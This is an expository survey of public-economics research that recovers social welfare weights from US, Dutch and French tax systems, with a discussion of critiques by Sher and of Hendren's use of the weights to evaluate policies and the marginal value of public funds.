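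With an elasticity of 0.3, the average weight on the top one percent was above 0.6 in 1990, 2000 and 2010. The weights were nearly equal up to the 80th percentile. Under conventional assumptions, the top one percent would have almost no weight, and a household on $60,000 would have a third of the weight of one on $20,000.

The calculation leaves out state taxes and the withdrawal of some benefits as income rises. This makes little difference for high earners, but the flat weights on low earners are less reliable, because benefit withdrawal and the decision whether to work matter more at low incomes.

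In 1980 the top weight was much lower. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut the top rate on earnings from 50 to 28 percent, which alone would raise the top weight from 0.40 to 0.77 with α at 2 and an elasticity of 0.3. Americans may have become more generous towards high earners during the 1980s. But the reform also removed many deductions, probably because legislators thought that high earners were paying less than the official 50 percent on an extra dollar. If so, the 1980 weight is too low, and the reform may have brought the tax code closer to values that had hardly changed. Rougher estimates going back to 1920 vary enormously, which makes it hard to believe that the weights reflect a society's stable values.

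### What unequal growth cost

The choice of year matters when using the weights. From 1979 to 2010, average disposable income in the United States grew by 1.5 percent a year, but the highest earners gained the most. Lockwood and Weinzierl asked what growth rate, the same for every group, would have raised weighted welfare by as much. The next table shows by what percentage that rate falls short of the actual one.

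| Year of the weights | Elasticity 0.1 | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 3.8% | 12.5% | 29.2% |
| 1990 | 1.2% | 3.6% | 7.7% |
| 2000 | 1.6% | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| 2010 | 1.4% | 4.3% | 9.1% |

In the baseline, with the 2010 weights and an elasticity of 0.3, unequal growth cost 4.3 percent. Someone with those weights would have accepted growth of about 1.44 percent a year instead of 1.5 to keep inequality at its 1979 level. The cost is small because the 2010 weights count a dollar for the rich almost as much as a dollar for anyone else. With the 1980 weights, the cost is three times as large.

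The measured severity of a recession also depends on which weights are used. The downturn of 2007 to 2010 cost the average household 12.3 percent of a year's disposable income, but the losses fell mainly on high earners. It was as bad as an equally shared loss of 9.4 percent under the 2010 weights, or 4.6 percent under the 1980 weights.

### The trilemma

Lockwood and Weinzierl describe their result as a trilemma, because at most two of these statements can be true:

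- The recovered weights reflect the public's values.
- The elasticity that people believe in is in the conventional range, up to about 0.4.
- Society gives top earners very little weight.

If the weights reflect public values and people hold conventional beliefs about the elasticity, then society gives top earners a good deal of weight. If the weights reflect public values but society gives top earners almost no weight, people must believe in an elasticity somewhere from 1.0 to more than 1.4. If beliefs are conventional and society gives top earners almost no weight, the recovered weights can't be the public's, because a government that shared these views would have taxed top earners far more heavily.

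Little evidence supports the idea that people believed in a very high elasticity. Lockwood and Weinzierl found no survey that asks Americans how strongly taxes affect earnings. The World Values Survey asks whether incomes should be more equal or whether larger differences are needed as incentives. The answers moved roughly in line with tax policy, but nobody can convert them into an elasticity. The Congressional Budget Office put the elasticity of labour supply at 0.1 to 0.3 in both 1978 and 2012.

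Mistaken beliefs may have contributed to the 1986 tax cut. Around that time, the economist Lawrence Lindsey estimated an elasticity above 1.5 for high earners. With α at 2, an elasticity of 1.5 puts the revenue-maximising rate at 25 percent, so someone who believed the estimate could have supported the cut to 28 percent without giving any weight to top earners' gains. But the top weight was still high in 2010, after later studies had found elasticities of only 0.4 to 0.6.

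The evidence that policy departs from public values looks stronger at first. In the General Social Survey since 1977, only about 35 percent of Americans have agreed that politics serves or listens to the average citizen. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that policy responds much more to the opinions of high earners than to those of middle earners. In Gallup polls from 1992 to 2014, a clear majority said upper-income people pay too little tax.

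Lockwood and Weinzierl then tested how firmly people hold this last opinion. They put Gallup's question to about 200 people online, after showing some of them how income, federal tax payments or both are divided among income groups. They reweighted the answers to match the political leanings of Gallup's respondents.

| Information shown first | Rich pay too little | Fair share | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
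| None | 71% | 22% | 7% |
| Shares of income | 59% | 29% | 12% |
| Shares of tax | 34% | 40% | 26% |
| Both | 48% | 28% | 24% |

Seeing who pays the tax halved the share who wanted the rich to pay more, from 71 to 34 percent. That drop is too large to be chance, but the drop to 59 percent in another group could be, because each group had only about 40 to 55 people. Lockwood and Weinzierl conclude that they can't tell whether Americans are satisfied with the tax system or lack the influence to change it.

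The Gallup question would not settle the matter even if the answers were stable, because it records only the direction in which people want taxes on the rich to change. Two voters could both answer that the rich pay too little and still give top earners very different weights. With an elasticity of 0.3 and α at 1.5, a voter who wants to raise the top rate from 35 to 45 percent gives top earners a weight of 0.63, while a voter who gives them the conventional weight of about 0.04 would want a rate of 68 percent.

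### Dutch election programmes

In the Netherlands, political parties publish their tax plans in enough detail for an analyst to infer the welfare weights each plan implies. Before every national election since 1986, the official forecaster, CPB, has calculated how the parties' programmes would affect the budget, employment and incomes. Parties take part voluntarily and quote the figures in their campaigns. The programmes also shape what governments do afterwards. Of the measures in the 2012 coalition agreement, 92 percent had appeared in a party's programme.

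Jacobs and colleagues studied four parties' programmes for the 2002 election. They calculated marginal rates with CPB's tax-benefit calculator and took the distribution of earnings from a sample of about 29,000 employees. To match CPB's model of the labour market, they set the compensated elasticity of earnings for people in work at 0.25 and the participation elasticity at 0.16. The parties therefore had access to the same estimates as the analysts, unlike American voters. Jacobs and colleagues call the results "political weights" because a party may design its plan to win votes or prepare for coalition talks as well as to express its values.

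All four parties gave the most weight to people around the middle. The weights rise from the lowest earners to about the 25th percentile, stay level until about the median and then fall to around zero for the rich. People without jobs get only slightly more weight than the lowest earners. The weights rise at the bottom largely because Dutch earnings cluster around the middle and marginal tax rates increase up to the median, partly because housing and child subsidies phase out.

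The next table shows how each plan would have changed the existing system. The last column uses the variance of the weights to measure how far each party departed from that system.

| Party | Main tax and benefit changes | Effect on the weights | Departure from existing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist Party (left) | Higher rates throughout, a 72% rate above €213,358, higher benefits | More for people without jobs and near the middle, less for the rich | 14% |
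| Labour Party (centre-left) | In-work tax credit withdrawn from higher earners | Less for the rich | 2–3% |
| Christian Democrats (centre-right) | More means-tested support, withdrawn more gradually | Less for the middle | 5% |
| VVD (right, pro-market) | Top rate cut by 3 points, larger in-work credit | More for the rich | 2–3% |

The left-wing parties gave more weight to the poor and less to the rich than the right-wing parties did, as their voters would expect. But the differences were small, which Jacobs and colleagues interpret as a strong status quo bias. The pattern probably extends beyond one election, since Dutch marginal tax rates barely changed between 2001 and 2011, under six governments.

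Small differences in weights do not prove that the parties had similar values. On these assumptions, the revenue-maximising top rate is about 57 percent, and a cut of three points from there raises the top weight by only about 0.1. If the VVD wanted a much larger cut but thought it impossible within one term, most of the weight we infer from its plan would come from the system it inherited. The direction in which each party wanted to move is better evidence of its values than the level of its weights.

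### The rich, the middle and the parties' motives

The Dutch study's description of the weight on the rich changed between versions. In *Redistributive Politics and the Tyranny of the Middle Class*, Zoutman, Jacobs and Jongen (2016) reported that every party gave the rich a slightly negative weight, so cutting the top rate would have raised revenue. The abstract of the 2017 article calls the weight "close to zero", although the main estimate is still slightly negative. The cautious wording is better because a modest error in the elasticity would change the sign. Halving the elasticities would raise a weight of zero to 0.5. The weight on the highest-paid is also positive when the analysis covers only households' main earners, who respond less to taxes.

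Zoutman and colleagues also suggest that a mistaken belief could explain the high top rates. CPB's figures for the budget left out behavioural responses, so a higher top rate always appeared to bring in money, even if it would have lost some. A party that relied on these figures could have overtaxed the rich without wishing them harm.

A uniform mistake about the elasticity can't explain why the middle gets more weight than the poor, because it leaves the order of the weights unchanged. When Jacobs and colleagues raised or lowered the elasticities by half, the weights still rose from the poor to the middle for every party.

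They think politics explains this pattern better. Middle earners are numerous, so parties compete for their votes. In some models of elections, the winning candidate comes from the middle and taxes both poorer and richer people to benefit people like herself. The economist George Stigler argued in 1970 that middle-income groups can form a stable coalition against both ends of the income distribution. Left-wing parties may also give up some redistribution to attract voters who agree with them on other issues.

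Other political motives would keep the parties close to the existing system. Dutch parties have to govern in coalitions, so they have reason not to campaign on a plan that no partner could accept. People who benefit from the current rules may also be organised well enough to block reforms.

These explanations fit the weights, but the study does not test them against each other, and several predict the same peak in the middle. A party might also keep marginal rates low for the working poor because it thinks work gives people dignity. An inversion that ignores this motive underestimates the weight on the working poor.

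Politicians may also misunderstand the tax system, for instance by confusing marginal and average rates. Jacobs and colleagues accept that the weights would then no longer show what the parties wanted. The Socialist plan contains a likely example. It would have withdrawn the last of a child subsidy at €90,000, which makes the weights rise and fall sharply around that income. The party probably wanted to stop paying the subsidy to well-off families and had to draw the line somewhere, but the weights imply that it cared much more about families just below €90,000 than about families just above it.

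### Citizens' views and political influence

Le Grand, Ragot and Rodrigues (2025), in *The Welfare of Nations*, build political influence into the social welfare function itself. In their theory, each citizen has a view of how much everyone's well-being should count, and the government adds up these views, giving some citizens more influence than others. With two groups of equal size, the rich and the poor, the utility weight on the rich is

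ω_rich = ½ · p_rich · v_rich(rich) + ½ · p_poor · v_poor(rich)

where p is a group's influence and v_poor(rich) is the weight that the poor think the rich should have. The weight on the poor has the same form.

Suppose the weights are 1.5 for the rich and 0.5 for the poor. One explanation is that both groups have an influence of 1 and agree on these weights. Another is that each group cares only about itself, giving itself a weight of 2 and the other group nothing, while the rich have an influence of 1.5 and the poor 0.5. Both societies would choose the same taxes, the first because of its values and the second because of the power of the rich.

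Le Grand and colleagues apply the theory to France and the United States between 1995 and 2007, when taxes were 40 percent of national income in France and 26 percent in the United States. In their model, households have uncertain earnings and save for bad times, and the government chooses public debt and taxes on labour, capital and consumption. The researchers look for the utility weights that would make each country's actual system optimal in the long run.

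People in the model have one of ten levels of productivity, y, but the tax system gives only two conditions on the ten weights. A third comes from requiring the weights to average one. Le Grand and colleagues therefore assume a curve with three parameters:

log ω = a + b · log y + c · (log y)²

The estimated weights rise with productivity in the United States but are U-shaped in France, lowest in the middle and highest at the top. The weights on money differ much less between the two countries. In both, they fall over the first four fifths of the labour income distribution, because an extra dollar adds more utility for poorer people, and then rise.

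To see how much the utility weights matter, Le Grand and colleagues looked for the US tax system that would bring the US weights as close as possible to the French ones. Labour taxes would become far more progressive. An American who earns twice as much as another now keeps about 1.8 times as much after labour tax, and under the new system the ratio would be about 1.35. The Gini coefficient of wealth would fall from 78 to 63, below the French figure of 68. The tax on capital would drop from 36 to 9 percent, and public debt would rise from 63 to 299 percent of national income. Debt that high is so far outside the data that the exact numbers are not very reliable.

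Le Grand and colleagues conclude that social preferences are a primary driver of taxes and inequality. The simulation supports this only if "social preferences" includes political power. The simulation would give the same result if the French poor had a higher weight because they were better organised rather than because the French public wanted to help them. In a preliminary version of the paper, Le Grand and colleagues (2024) say that voting rules, bargaining and lobbying all affect the estimated weights, which summarise the outcome of the whole political process.

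The later attempt to separate views from influence relies on two assumptions. The first is that a group's influence is proportional to its turnout, measured in the 2008 US and 2007 French presidential elections. Turnout rises with income in both countries, but it does not capture lobbying or donations. The second is that citizens are as self-interested as the estimated social weights allow.

On these assumptions, most of the American middle class comes out as "libertarian", meaning that it gives more weight to richer people, and most of the French middle class as "egalitarian". But the method could hardly have given a different answer, because in its solution the weight that any group gives to another group k is proportional to ω_k − 1, or how far k's social weight is above or below the average. All citizens therefore agree on which other groups should count for more and differ only in how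 strongly they feel about it. If rich Americans owed their high weight entirely to lobbying, the method would still imply that the middle class wanted them to have it.

To separate values from power, researchers need evidence on one of them from outside the tax system. Le Grand and colleagues cite an experiment by Ingvild Almås and others in which Americans and Norwegians divided money between strangers. The Americans accepted more inequality. This suggests that values explain part of the difference between American and European taxes, though it does not show how much.

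If people's views were measured, an analyst could solve the equation for influence instead. Suppose a survey found that the rich want weights of 1.8 for themselves and 0.2 for the poor, while the poor want 0.6 for the rich and 1.4 for themselves. With equal influence, the social weights would be 1.2 for the rich and 0.8 for the poor. If the tax system implied 1.5 and 0.5, the rich would need three times the influence of the poor. Researchers would have to ask respondents how much people's gains should count, a harder question than whether the rich pay too little. The answers may also depend on what respondents have just read about who pays, as Lockwood and Weinzierl found with the easier question.

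## Judging fairness by the recovered weights

We can ask if the recovered weights are fair regardless of whether they come from values, power or mistakes. Researchers usually check whether the weights fall as income rises, whether people with equal incomes get equal weight, and whether the weights match an ethical standard chosen in advance.

### Comparing the weights

Utilitarians normally expect the weights to fall as income rises, and the nearly flat US weights fail this test badly. If the analyst has the elasticities right, a failure shows that the policy is not optimal for a utilitarian government. It doesn't show that the government favours the rich, because officials may have overestimated how strongly people respond to taxes. People with higher incomes may also have greater needs, for instance because more of them support large families.

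Comparing people with equal incomes is harder. Suppose a government could tax two groups at different rates but taxes both at 40%. One group has an elasticity of 0.2 and the other 0.5. Taking a dollar from the first group raises 87 cents, and taking one from the second raises 67 cents. The implied weights are therefore 0.87 and 0.67, even though the government treats the groups identically. To give both groups a weight of 0.87, it would have to cut the second group's rate to 21%.

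Unequal weights at the same income are therefore weak evidence of favouritism. They show only that the government could have raised the same money with less loss of well-being, and perhaps it didn't because it thought separate rates unfair. Where a policy does rank or pay groups differently, as PROGRESA did with indigenous households, the weights help to separate favouritism from differences in how much each group gains. Whether a policy favours a group is a different question from whether it treats people of equal merit equally.

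If the recovered weights differ from those an ethical standard implies, the policy is not the best one by that standard, but the standard may be wrong. A match doesn't prove that the government holds the standard, since several standards can imply the same weights.

### From money to utility

A person's utility weight is their welfare weight divided by their marginal utility. With logarithmic utility, marginal utility is one divided by consumption, so the utility weight equals the welfare weight times consumption. If two people who consume $20,000 and $60,000 a year have equal welfare weights, the richer person's utility counts three times as much as the poorer person's.

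Other utility functions give other answers. Suppose marginal utility is 1/c^r, where c is consumption and r measures how fast marginal utility falls. Logarithmic utility is the case where r is 1. The table shows the richer person's utility weight as a multiple of the poorer person's, for two policies.

| r | Both have the same welfare weight | Poorer person has twice the welfare weight |
|---|---|---|
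| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 9.00 | 4.50 |

The policy in the last column favours the poorer person's well-being if r is 0.5 and the richer person's if r is 1, with the switch at about 0.63.

We cannot learn r from data on how people respond to taxes. In the model Saez and Stantcheva use, utility is u(c − v), where v is the dollar cost of the effort of earning. People choose their earnings to make c − v as large as possible, whether u is a straight line or a steeply flattening curve. We can infer the shape of u from choices between gambles, but not how one person's utility compares with another's. If we doubled all of one person's utility numbers, that person would still choose the same job and the same gambles, but the same policy would now imply half the utility weight for them. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey likewise note that we can't determine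 average utility from data without some assumption about how to compare people.

Even a reliable measure of marginal utility might not settle what is fair. In December 2012, Saez and Stantcheva surveyed about 1,100 Americans online. One question described two people with the same earnings and taxes. The first loved expensive restaurants and travel and always felt short of money, while the second was frugal and content. A utilitarian would give a tax break to the big spender, who gets more out of an extra dollar. Among respondents, 4 percent chose the big spender, 21 percent chose the frugal person, and 74 percent thought both equally deserving.

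### Weights that depend on more than utility

Saez and Stantcheva designed their generalised weights to capture such views. The weights can depend on things that don't affect a person's utility and ignore things that do, such as a love of leisure.

Saez and Stantcheva's libertarian weights rise with the tax a person pays, because on this view people are entitled to their earnings and become more deserving as the government takes more. To set incentives aside, they first assume that taxes don't change what anyone earns. A utilitarian government would then equalise all after-tax incomes with a 100% tax, provided that everyone has the same utility function and marginal utility falls as consumption rises. With purely libertarian weights, the best marginal rate would be zero.

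A mixture of these views gives a tax rate in between. Suppose a person's weight falls as consumption minus α times taxes paid rises. With incomes fixed, the best marginal tax rate is 1/(1 + α), which is 50% if α is 1. At that α, suppose one person consumes $20,000 and pays no tax, while another consumes $60,000 and pays $40,000. Consumption minus tax is $20,000 for both, so both get the same weight. A utilitarian with logarithmic utility would say that this policy counts the richer person's well-being three times as much as the poorer person's. Someone who holds the mixed view would say that the richer person needs a dollar less but has already contributed more, and that these differences cancel out.

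Under equality of opportunity, society compensates people for a disadvantaged background but not for differences in merit among people with the same background. All the weight goes to people from disadvantaged backgrounds, so the average weight at each income depends on the share of people at that income who come from such backgrounds. Saez and Stantcheva calculated these weights from US data on people born in 1980–81, counting a background as disadvantaged if the parents' income was below the median. The next table compares these weights with utilitarian weights based on logarithmic utility.

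| Income percentile | Share from disadvantaged backgrounds above it | Average weight above it, equality of opportunity | Average weight above it, utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 44.3% | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 50th | 37.3% | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 75th | 30.3% | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 90th | 23.6% | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| 99th | 17.0% | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| 99.9th | 16.5% | 0.33 | 0.02 |

This utilitarian would find a recovered top weight of a third far too high, but equality of opportunity requires it. At an elasticity of 0.5, that weight lowers the best top tax rate from 56 to 47 percent. But at an elasticity of 0.25, the US top rate of 42.5 percent implied a top weight of 0.72, more than twice what equality of opportunity allows. The US rate fits this standard only if the elasticity is about 0.6.

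For a government that wants to relieve poverty, Saez and Stantcheva give equal weight to everyone whose disposable income is below the poverty line and none to anyone above it. Marginal tax rates are then at their revenue-maximising level above the line, and usually high below it too. If the government instead minimised the total shortfall below the line, it might subsidise the earnings of the poorest workers so heavily that they worked more than was good for them. Weights avoid this because they apply to people's gains after allowing for the effort of work.

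A government might also want to minimise the number of poor people. It would then put all the weight on people exactly at the poverty line and none on the poorest. A utilitarian would strongly object to that pattern, but it follows from a target that many governments publish. That target does not explain the high weights in the middle of the Dutch income distribution, because they extend up to the median earner, who is not poor by any usual definition.

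Weights can also depend on whether income comes from effort or luck. Suppose society wants to share gains from luck but let people keep what they earn through effort. If taxes are low, people work hard, most income comes from effort, and low taxes seem fair. If taxes are high, people work less, luck accounts for more of the remaining income, and high taxes seem fair. Two countries with the same principle could therefore end up with very different taxes. Saez and Stantcheva acknowledge that their method can't determine which outcome is better, even though everyone might prefer the one with low taxes.

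### What survey respondents considered fair

The same survey tested whether people think in these ways. Respondents compared a family that earned $50,000 and paid $15,000 in tax with one that earned $40,000 and paid $5,000. Both had $35,000 left. About 55 percent said the family that paid more tax was more deserving of a $1,000 tax break, and only 8 percent chose the other. When both families paid $10,000 in tax, 56 percent chose the one with the lower income and only 4 percent chose the one with the higher income. So most respondents were neither pure utilitarians nor pure libertarians.

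The first result is weaker evidence against utilitarianism than it seems. If earning the extra $10,000 took more effort, the higher-earning family was worse off, and a utilitarian would also favour it. Saez and Stantcheva reply that people's consumption changes too little with their hours of work for this to explain the answers, but the respondents may not have thought about effort that way.

Saez and Stantcheva also used random pairs of families to estimate α, the importance of taxes paid relative to consumption. If behavioural responses are ignored, the answers imply a best marginal tax rate of 85 percent for liberals and 57 percent for conservatives. The rate for all respondents was 73 percent, but it dropped to 63 percent without the imaginary families that earned $1 million, so the exact rates mean little. The respondents were also users of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small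 paid tasks, and not a random sample of Americans.

The answers about work are more useful for judging the recovered weights. Respondents compared two people who each earned $30,000, one by working 60 hours a week at $10 an hour and the other by working 20 hours a week at $30 an hour. Just over half saw no difference, 43 percent favoured the one who worked longer, and 3 percent favoured the other. These answers are hard to reconcile with the low weight on the working poor in several European countries.

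Respondents also ranked four people living on benefits. About 95 percent put either a disabled person or an unemployed person looking for work first, rather than one of the two who were not looking. Saez and Stantcheva capture this view by giving no weight to "free loaders", people who would work if there were no benefits. If two in five non-workers were free loaders, the average weight on non-workers would fall by 40 percent. A low recovered weight on non-workers could therefore reflect a view about who deserves help, but most inversions give non-workers the highest weight.

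### Sher's objection

Sher uses an example with libertarian weights, given here in round numbers, to show how a cycle can arise. Groups A and B are equally large, and everyone has some savings to live on. Anyone who works earns $100,000 but would be just willing to do the work for $50,000.

The government can charge a person $50,000 whether or not they work. The person then works and keeps $50,000, which exactly makes up for the effort. If the government instead taxes all of the person's earnings, the person doesn't work and pays nothing. The person is equally well off either way. The table shows four policies, which all raise the same revenue.

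| Policy | Who works | Tax per member of A | Tax per member of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | $50,000 | $0 |
| 2 | A | $50,001 | −$1 |
| 3 | B | $1 | $49,999 |
| 4 | B | $0 | $50,000 |

Policy 2 is policy 1 with a dollar moved from each member of A to a member of B. Since A already pays more, policy 1 ranks above policy 2 under libertarian weights. Policy 3 is policy 4 with the same transfer, but B already pays more, so policy 3 ranks above policy 4.

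Each person is as well off under policy 2 as under policy 3, and as well off under policy 1 as under policy 4. Sher links the policies in each pair by a series of gradual changes in which nobody gains or loses and revenue stays constant. Welfare weights are used only to add up gains and losses, so the policies in each pair must rank as equally good. The resulting ranking is circular, with policy 1 better than policy 2, policy 2 as good as policy 3, policy 3 better than policy 4, and policy 4 as good as policy 1.

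Utilitarian weights don't have this problem. Each person's utility is the same under policies 1 and 4, so each person's weight is too, and moving a dollar from A to B is either good in both cases or bad in both. Sher proves that, at least in a model without income effects, weights are consistent if and only if each person's weight stays the same whenever that person's utility does, a property Sher calls "structural utilitarianism". Without this property, some policies form a cycle, even if everyone faces the same tax schedule.

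The condition leaves some room for other values, because weights can still differ between people for reasons that policy can't change. Equality of opportunity meets the condition if it gives a fixed weight to people from disadvantaged backgrounds. Poverty weights fail because someone who works long hours can be as well off as someone who works and consumes less, even though only the second person is below the poverty line. Libertarian weights become consistent if taxes don't affect earnings, as Sher shows in an earlier version of the paper. In that case, a person who pays more tax is always worse off, so a weight that depends on taxes paid also depends on utility.

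Saez and Stantcheva had already said that their theory applies only to small changes around an existing tax system. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because Sher finds that cycles can occur among policies that are arbitrarily close together. The result also affects how we read Saez and Stantcheva's survey. Someone who ranks tax policies consistently can't have libertarian weights, so any analyst who attributes such weights to them will mispredict some of their choices.

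Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet, whom Sher quotes, made a similar criticism in 2018. They prefer to keep an ordinary social welfare function and let ideas of fairness determine how it measures each person's well-being. Sher doubts that this can capture every value. A libertarian, for example, objects to taxation itself and doesn't just think that heavily taxed people deserve the next dollar more. Sher suggests a social objective that adds up people's utilities and subtracts a moral penalty for the tax each person pays.

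If this cost rises at an increasing rate with the tax, the libertarian part of the objective ranks policy 3 first, policies 1 and 4 equal second, and policy 2 last. This removes the cycle, but only because policy 3 now ranks above policy 2, even though nobody is better off under policy 3. Such an objective could even favour a policy that makes everyone worse off, if that policy reduces taxes enough. Sher accepts this as a consequence of taking rights seriously, but many economists would not. One attraction of Saez and Stantcheva's weights is that if a policy is locally optimal under them, there is no small reform that everyone would prefer.

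### Can any policy be made to look principled?

If weights may depend on anything, an analyst can find a characteristic that varies with the weights recovered from a policy and declare it to be the government's principle. Sher compares such weights to a "get out of jail free" card that lets economists ignore ethical questions. Mathematically, a weight could be based on race as easily as on effort. Saez and Stantcheva agree that their method does not determine what the weights ought to be.

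Saez and Stantcheva even tailor the weights to the reform being considered. Utilitarians would often tax people with the same income differently if a visible trait such as height predicted their earning power, which most people find unfair. To explain why, Saez and Stantcheva first put all the weight on whichever group pays the higher rate. But if both groups start with the same rate, their weights are equal, and lowering the rate for the group whose income responds more to taxes still looks worthwhile. They therefore let the weights depend on the direction of the reform too, so that all the weight goes to whichever group would end up paying a higher rate than the other.

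The resulting principle is reasonable. It allows a government to discriminate against a group only if that group benefits. Under it, a single rate is best in the earlier example with elasticities of 0.2 and 0.5, unless that rate exceeds 67 percent, the revenue-maximising rate for the more responsive group. However, Saez and Stantcheva designed the weights to produce this result, so an analyst can't use a single tax rate as evidence that a government holds the principle.

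Using utility weights instead does not avoid the problem, because Saez and Stantcheva can find the weights that fit a policy only after they have found the policy.

A principle explains more if it predicts the weights before anyone has recovered them. Equality of opportunity does this, because data on social mobility determine its weight on top earners, about a third, without reference to taxes. An analyst can then test that prediction against the actual tax system. It fails for the United States at an elasticity of 0.25. A principle is also more credible if it fits several policies of the same government, or if people endorse it when asked. The survey gives some support to the view that taxes paid should count. But without an independent estimate of α, that view could fit almost any set of weights between the utilitarian and libertarian extremes.

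## Using the weights to evaluate other policies

People who reject the values behind a tax system can still use the weights recovered from it, because each weight is also what it costs the government to make people at that income one dollar better off through taxes. Hendren argues that these costs should be used to weigh gains against losses from any other policy, such as a merger or a new regulation. An analyst can then work out whether the tax system could achieve the same result more cheaply.

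### The compensation tests

In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed a way to judge policies without deciding whose gains matter more. A policy passes his test if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. A year later John Hicks added a second test, which a policy fails if the government could make everyone better off with transfers alone than with the policy.

If the government can move money between any two people at no cost, a policy passes both tests when its total dollar gains exceed its total dollar losses, no matter who gains or loses. Critics have long objected that this ignores inequality.

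Hendren traces the problem to the assumption that transfers are costless. Real governments tax incomes, and people respond by changing how much they earn. Hicks himself wrote that where compensation reduces output, "this loss will have to be taken into account". In 2000 the economist Stephen Coate proposed comparing policies with what real taxes could achieve, and suggested looking for prices that capture the cost of moving money between groups. Hendren shows that the inverse welfare weights are those prices for small changes.

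To apply the weights to another policy, let s(y) be the amount that people with income y would pay to have it. This amount is negative if the policy harms them. The policy passes if the average of s(y) × g(y) across the population is positive.

### A regulation that fails one test and passes the other

A hypothetical regulation is worth $100 to each low earner and costs each high earner $130. The two groups are the same size, and the regulation has no net effect on the government's budget, even after people respond to it. The low earners' weight is 1.15 and the high earners' is 0.65.

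The unweighted sum is $100 − $130, or −$30 for each pair of people, so the regulation fails the original tests. If transfers were costless, the government could instead take $130 from the high earner, give $100 to the low earner and split the remaining $30 between them, leaving both better off than under the regulation.

The weighted sum is 100 × 1.15 − 130 × 0.65, or +$30.50. Making the high earner $130 worse off through taxes raises only $84.50, because high earners report less income when their taxes rise. Making the low earner $100 better off costs $115. The government would be $30.50 short, so it can't match the regulation by changing taxes. The regulation therefore passes Hicks's test when transfers are made through real taxes.

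Kaldor's test works in the other direction. The government adopts the regulation and then uses taxes to cancel its effect on each group. Taking $100 back from the low earner saves the government $115, and giving the high earner $130 costs it $84.50. Both people are then as well off as they were before the regulation, and the government has $30.50 left to share between them. The regulation would pass as long as the high earner's loss was less than about $177.

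The weights can also turn a positive sum negative. Hendren describes a policy that gives $1.25 to the rich and takes $1 from the poor. The unweighted sum is positive, but the weighted sum is about −$0.34. If the government took the dollar from the poor through taxes instead, it could give the rich about $1.77. So even someone who wants to help the rich at the expense of the poor should prefer the tax change.

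A reader can accept these conclusions without agreeing with the values implied by 1.15 and 0.65. If a policy combined with the right tax changes makes everyone better off, anyone who gives every group a positive weight will approve of the package.

But the weights can't show whether the tax system itself redistributes too much or too little. Taking $1 from the poor and giving $1.77 to the rich has a weighted sum of zero, and so does any other small tax reform that balances the budget. To choose between such reforms, we still need a view about whose gains matter more. Hendren accepts a division of labour that goes back to Kaldor, who thought economists should take the desired distribution of income as given and find "the most convenient way of bringing it about".

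### The US estimates

Using US tax returns for 2012, Hendren estimates a weight of 1.15 for the lowest earners and 0.65 for the highest. The weights generally fall as income rises, and they fall below one near $43,000. Each dollar taken from the highest earners delivers about 57 cents to the lowest earners.

People's decisions about whether to work explain much of the high weight at the bottom. Hendren adds 0.09 to the cost of helping people who qualify for the earned income tax credit, because a larger credit leads more people to start working and claim it. His baseline weights rise slightly within the top 1 percent, but the rise would disappear if the elasticity for that group were 0.5 instead of 0.3.

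No two weights differ by more than a factor of two, which limits how far an analyst should discount anyone's gains. For example, a competition authority that judges mergers by a "consumer surplus standard" counts what consumers gain or lose and ignores the effect on profits. In his lecture slides, Hendren assumes that consumers' gains are spread evenly over the population and that all the profits go to the top 1 percent. Profits then get a weight of 0.77, compared with one for consumers. With these weights, a $100 million rise in profits counts as $77 million, so a merger that produced it would pass if consumers lost $70 million and fail if they lost $80 million. The consumer surplus standard would block both mergers, and an unweighted sum would allow both.

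Ignoring profits entirely would be right only if the top tax rate were close to the revenue-maximising rate. Bourguignon and Spadaro's high-elasticity results suggest that this is the case in France, but Hendren suspects that they got those results because their survey data include too few very high incomes.

### Growth since 1979

Kaldor and Hicks originally wanted to compare distributions of income, and Hendren uses the weights to do this for the United States. Suppose that growth gives a poor household $10,000 and a rich one $50,000, an average of $30,000. To share the growth equally, the government would have to take about $25,600 from the rich household to give the poor one about $14,400. Each household would then gain about $24,400, which is 19 percent less than the average.

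The calculation compares households at the same percentile in different years. Average household income rose by about $18,300 between 1979 and 2012. Hendren estimates that each household would have gained about $15,000 if the government had used taxes to share this growth equally. He concludes that unequal growth was worth 15–20 percent less than the average suggests. The table shows how much this estimate depends on the elasticity.

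| Elasticity | Gain per household if shared equally | Shortfall from $18,300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $17,000 | 7% |
| 0.3 (baseline) | $15,000 | 18% |
| 0.5 | $13,000 | 29% |

The baseline shortfall is roughly $400 billion across 119 million households. The loss is much larger than the 4.3 percent Lockwood and Weinzierl found with their flatter 2010 weights.

The measure of income also affects the result. Hendren leaves out government transfers such as Social Security and Medicare, because much of the transfer money low-income households receive goes to retired people. If these benefits grew faster than other income, growth was less unequal than in his figures, and the loss was smaller.

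The same method changes a few comparisons between countries. Average income is about $2,000 higher in the United States than in Austria or the Netherlands. But if the United States used taxes to copy either country's distribution of income, Americans at every point in the distribution would be poorer than their counterparts there. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same is true of Finland, where average income is $3,180 lower than in the United States.

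### Policies that cost the government money

The regulation in the example had no net effect on the budget, but most programmes cost money. Economists can compare such programmes using the marginal value of public funds (MVPF):

MVPF = what recipients would pay for the programme / its net cost to the government

The net cost includes any later changes in taxes and benefits. *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies* (Hendren and Sprung-Keyser, 2020) calculates the MVPF of 133 US policy changes from the past half-century.

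Suppose a training course costs $1,000 per person and is worth $1,000 to each trainee. If each trainee's higher earnings later bring in $200 of tax, the net cost is $800 and the MVPF is 1.25. If the extra tax came to $1,000 or more, the course would pay for itself.

The weights provide the standard that a programme has to meet. Let s be its value to people with income y, and c its net cost. Giving the same people the same benefit through a tax cut would cost s × g(y). The programme is cheaper if c is less than that, which means that

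s/c > 1/g(y)

The right-hand side is the MVPF of a tax cut for the same people. In the United States it is about 0.87 for the lowest earners and 1.54 for the highest. A programme that gives low earners 95 cents of benefit per dollar therefore passes, while one that gives high earners $1.40 fails.

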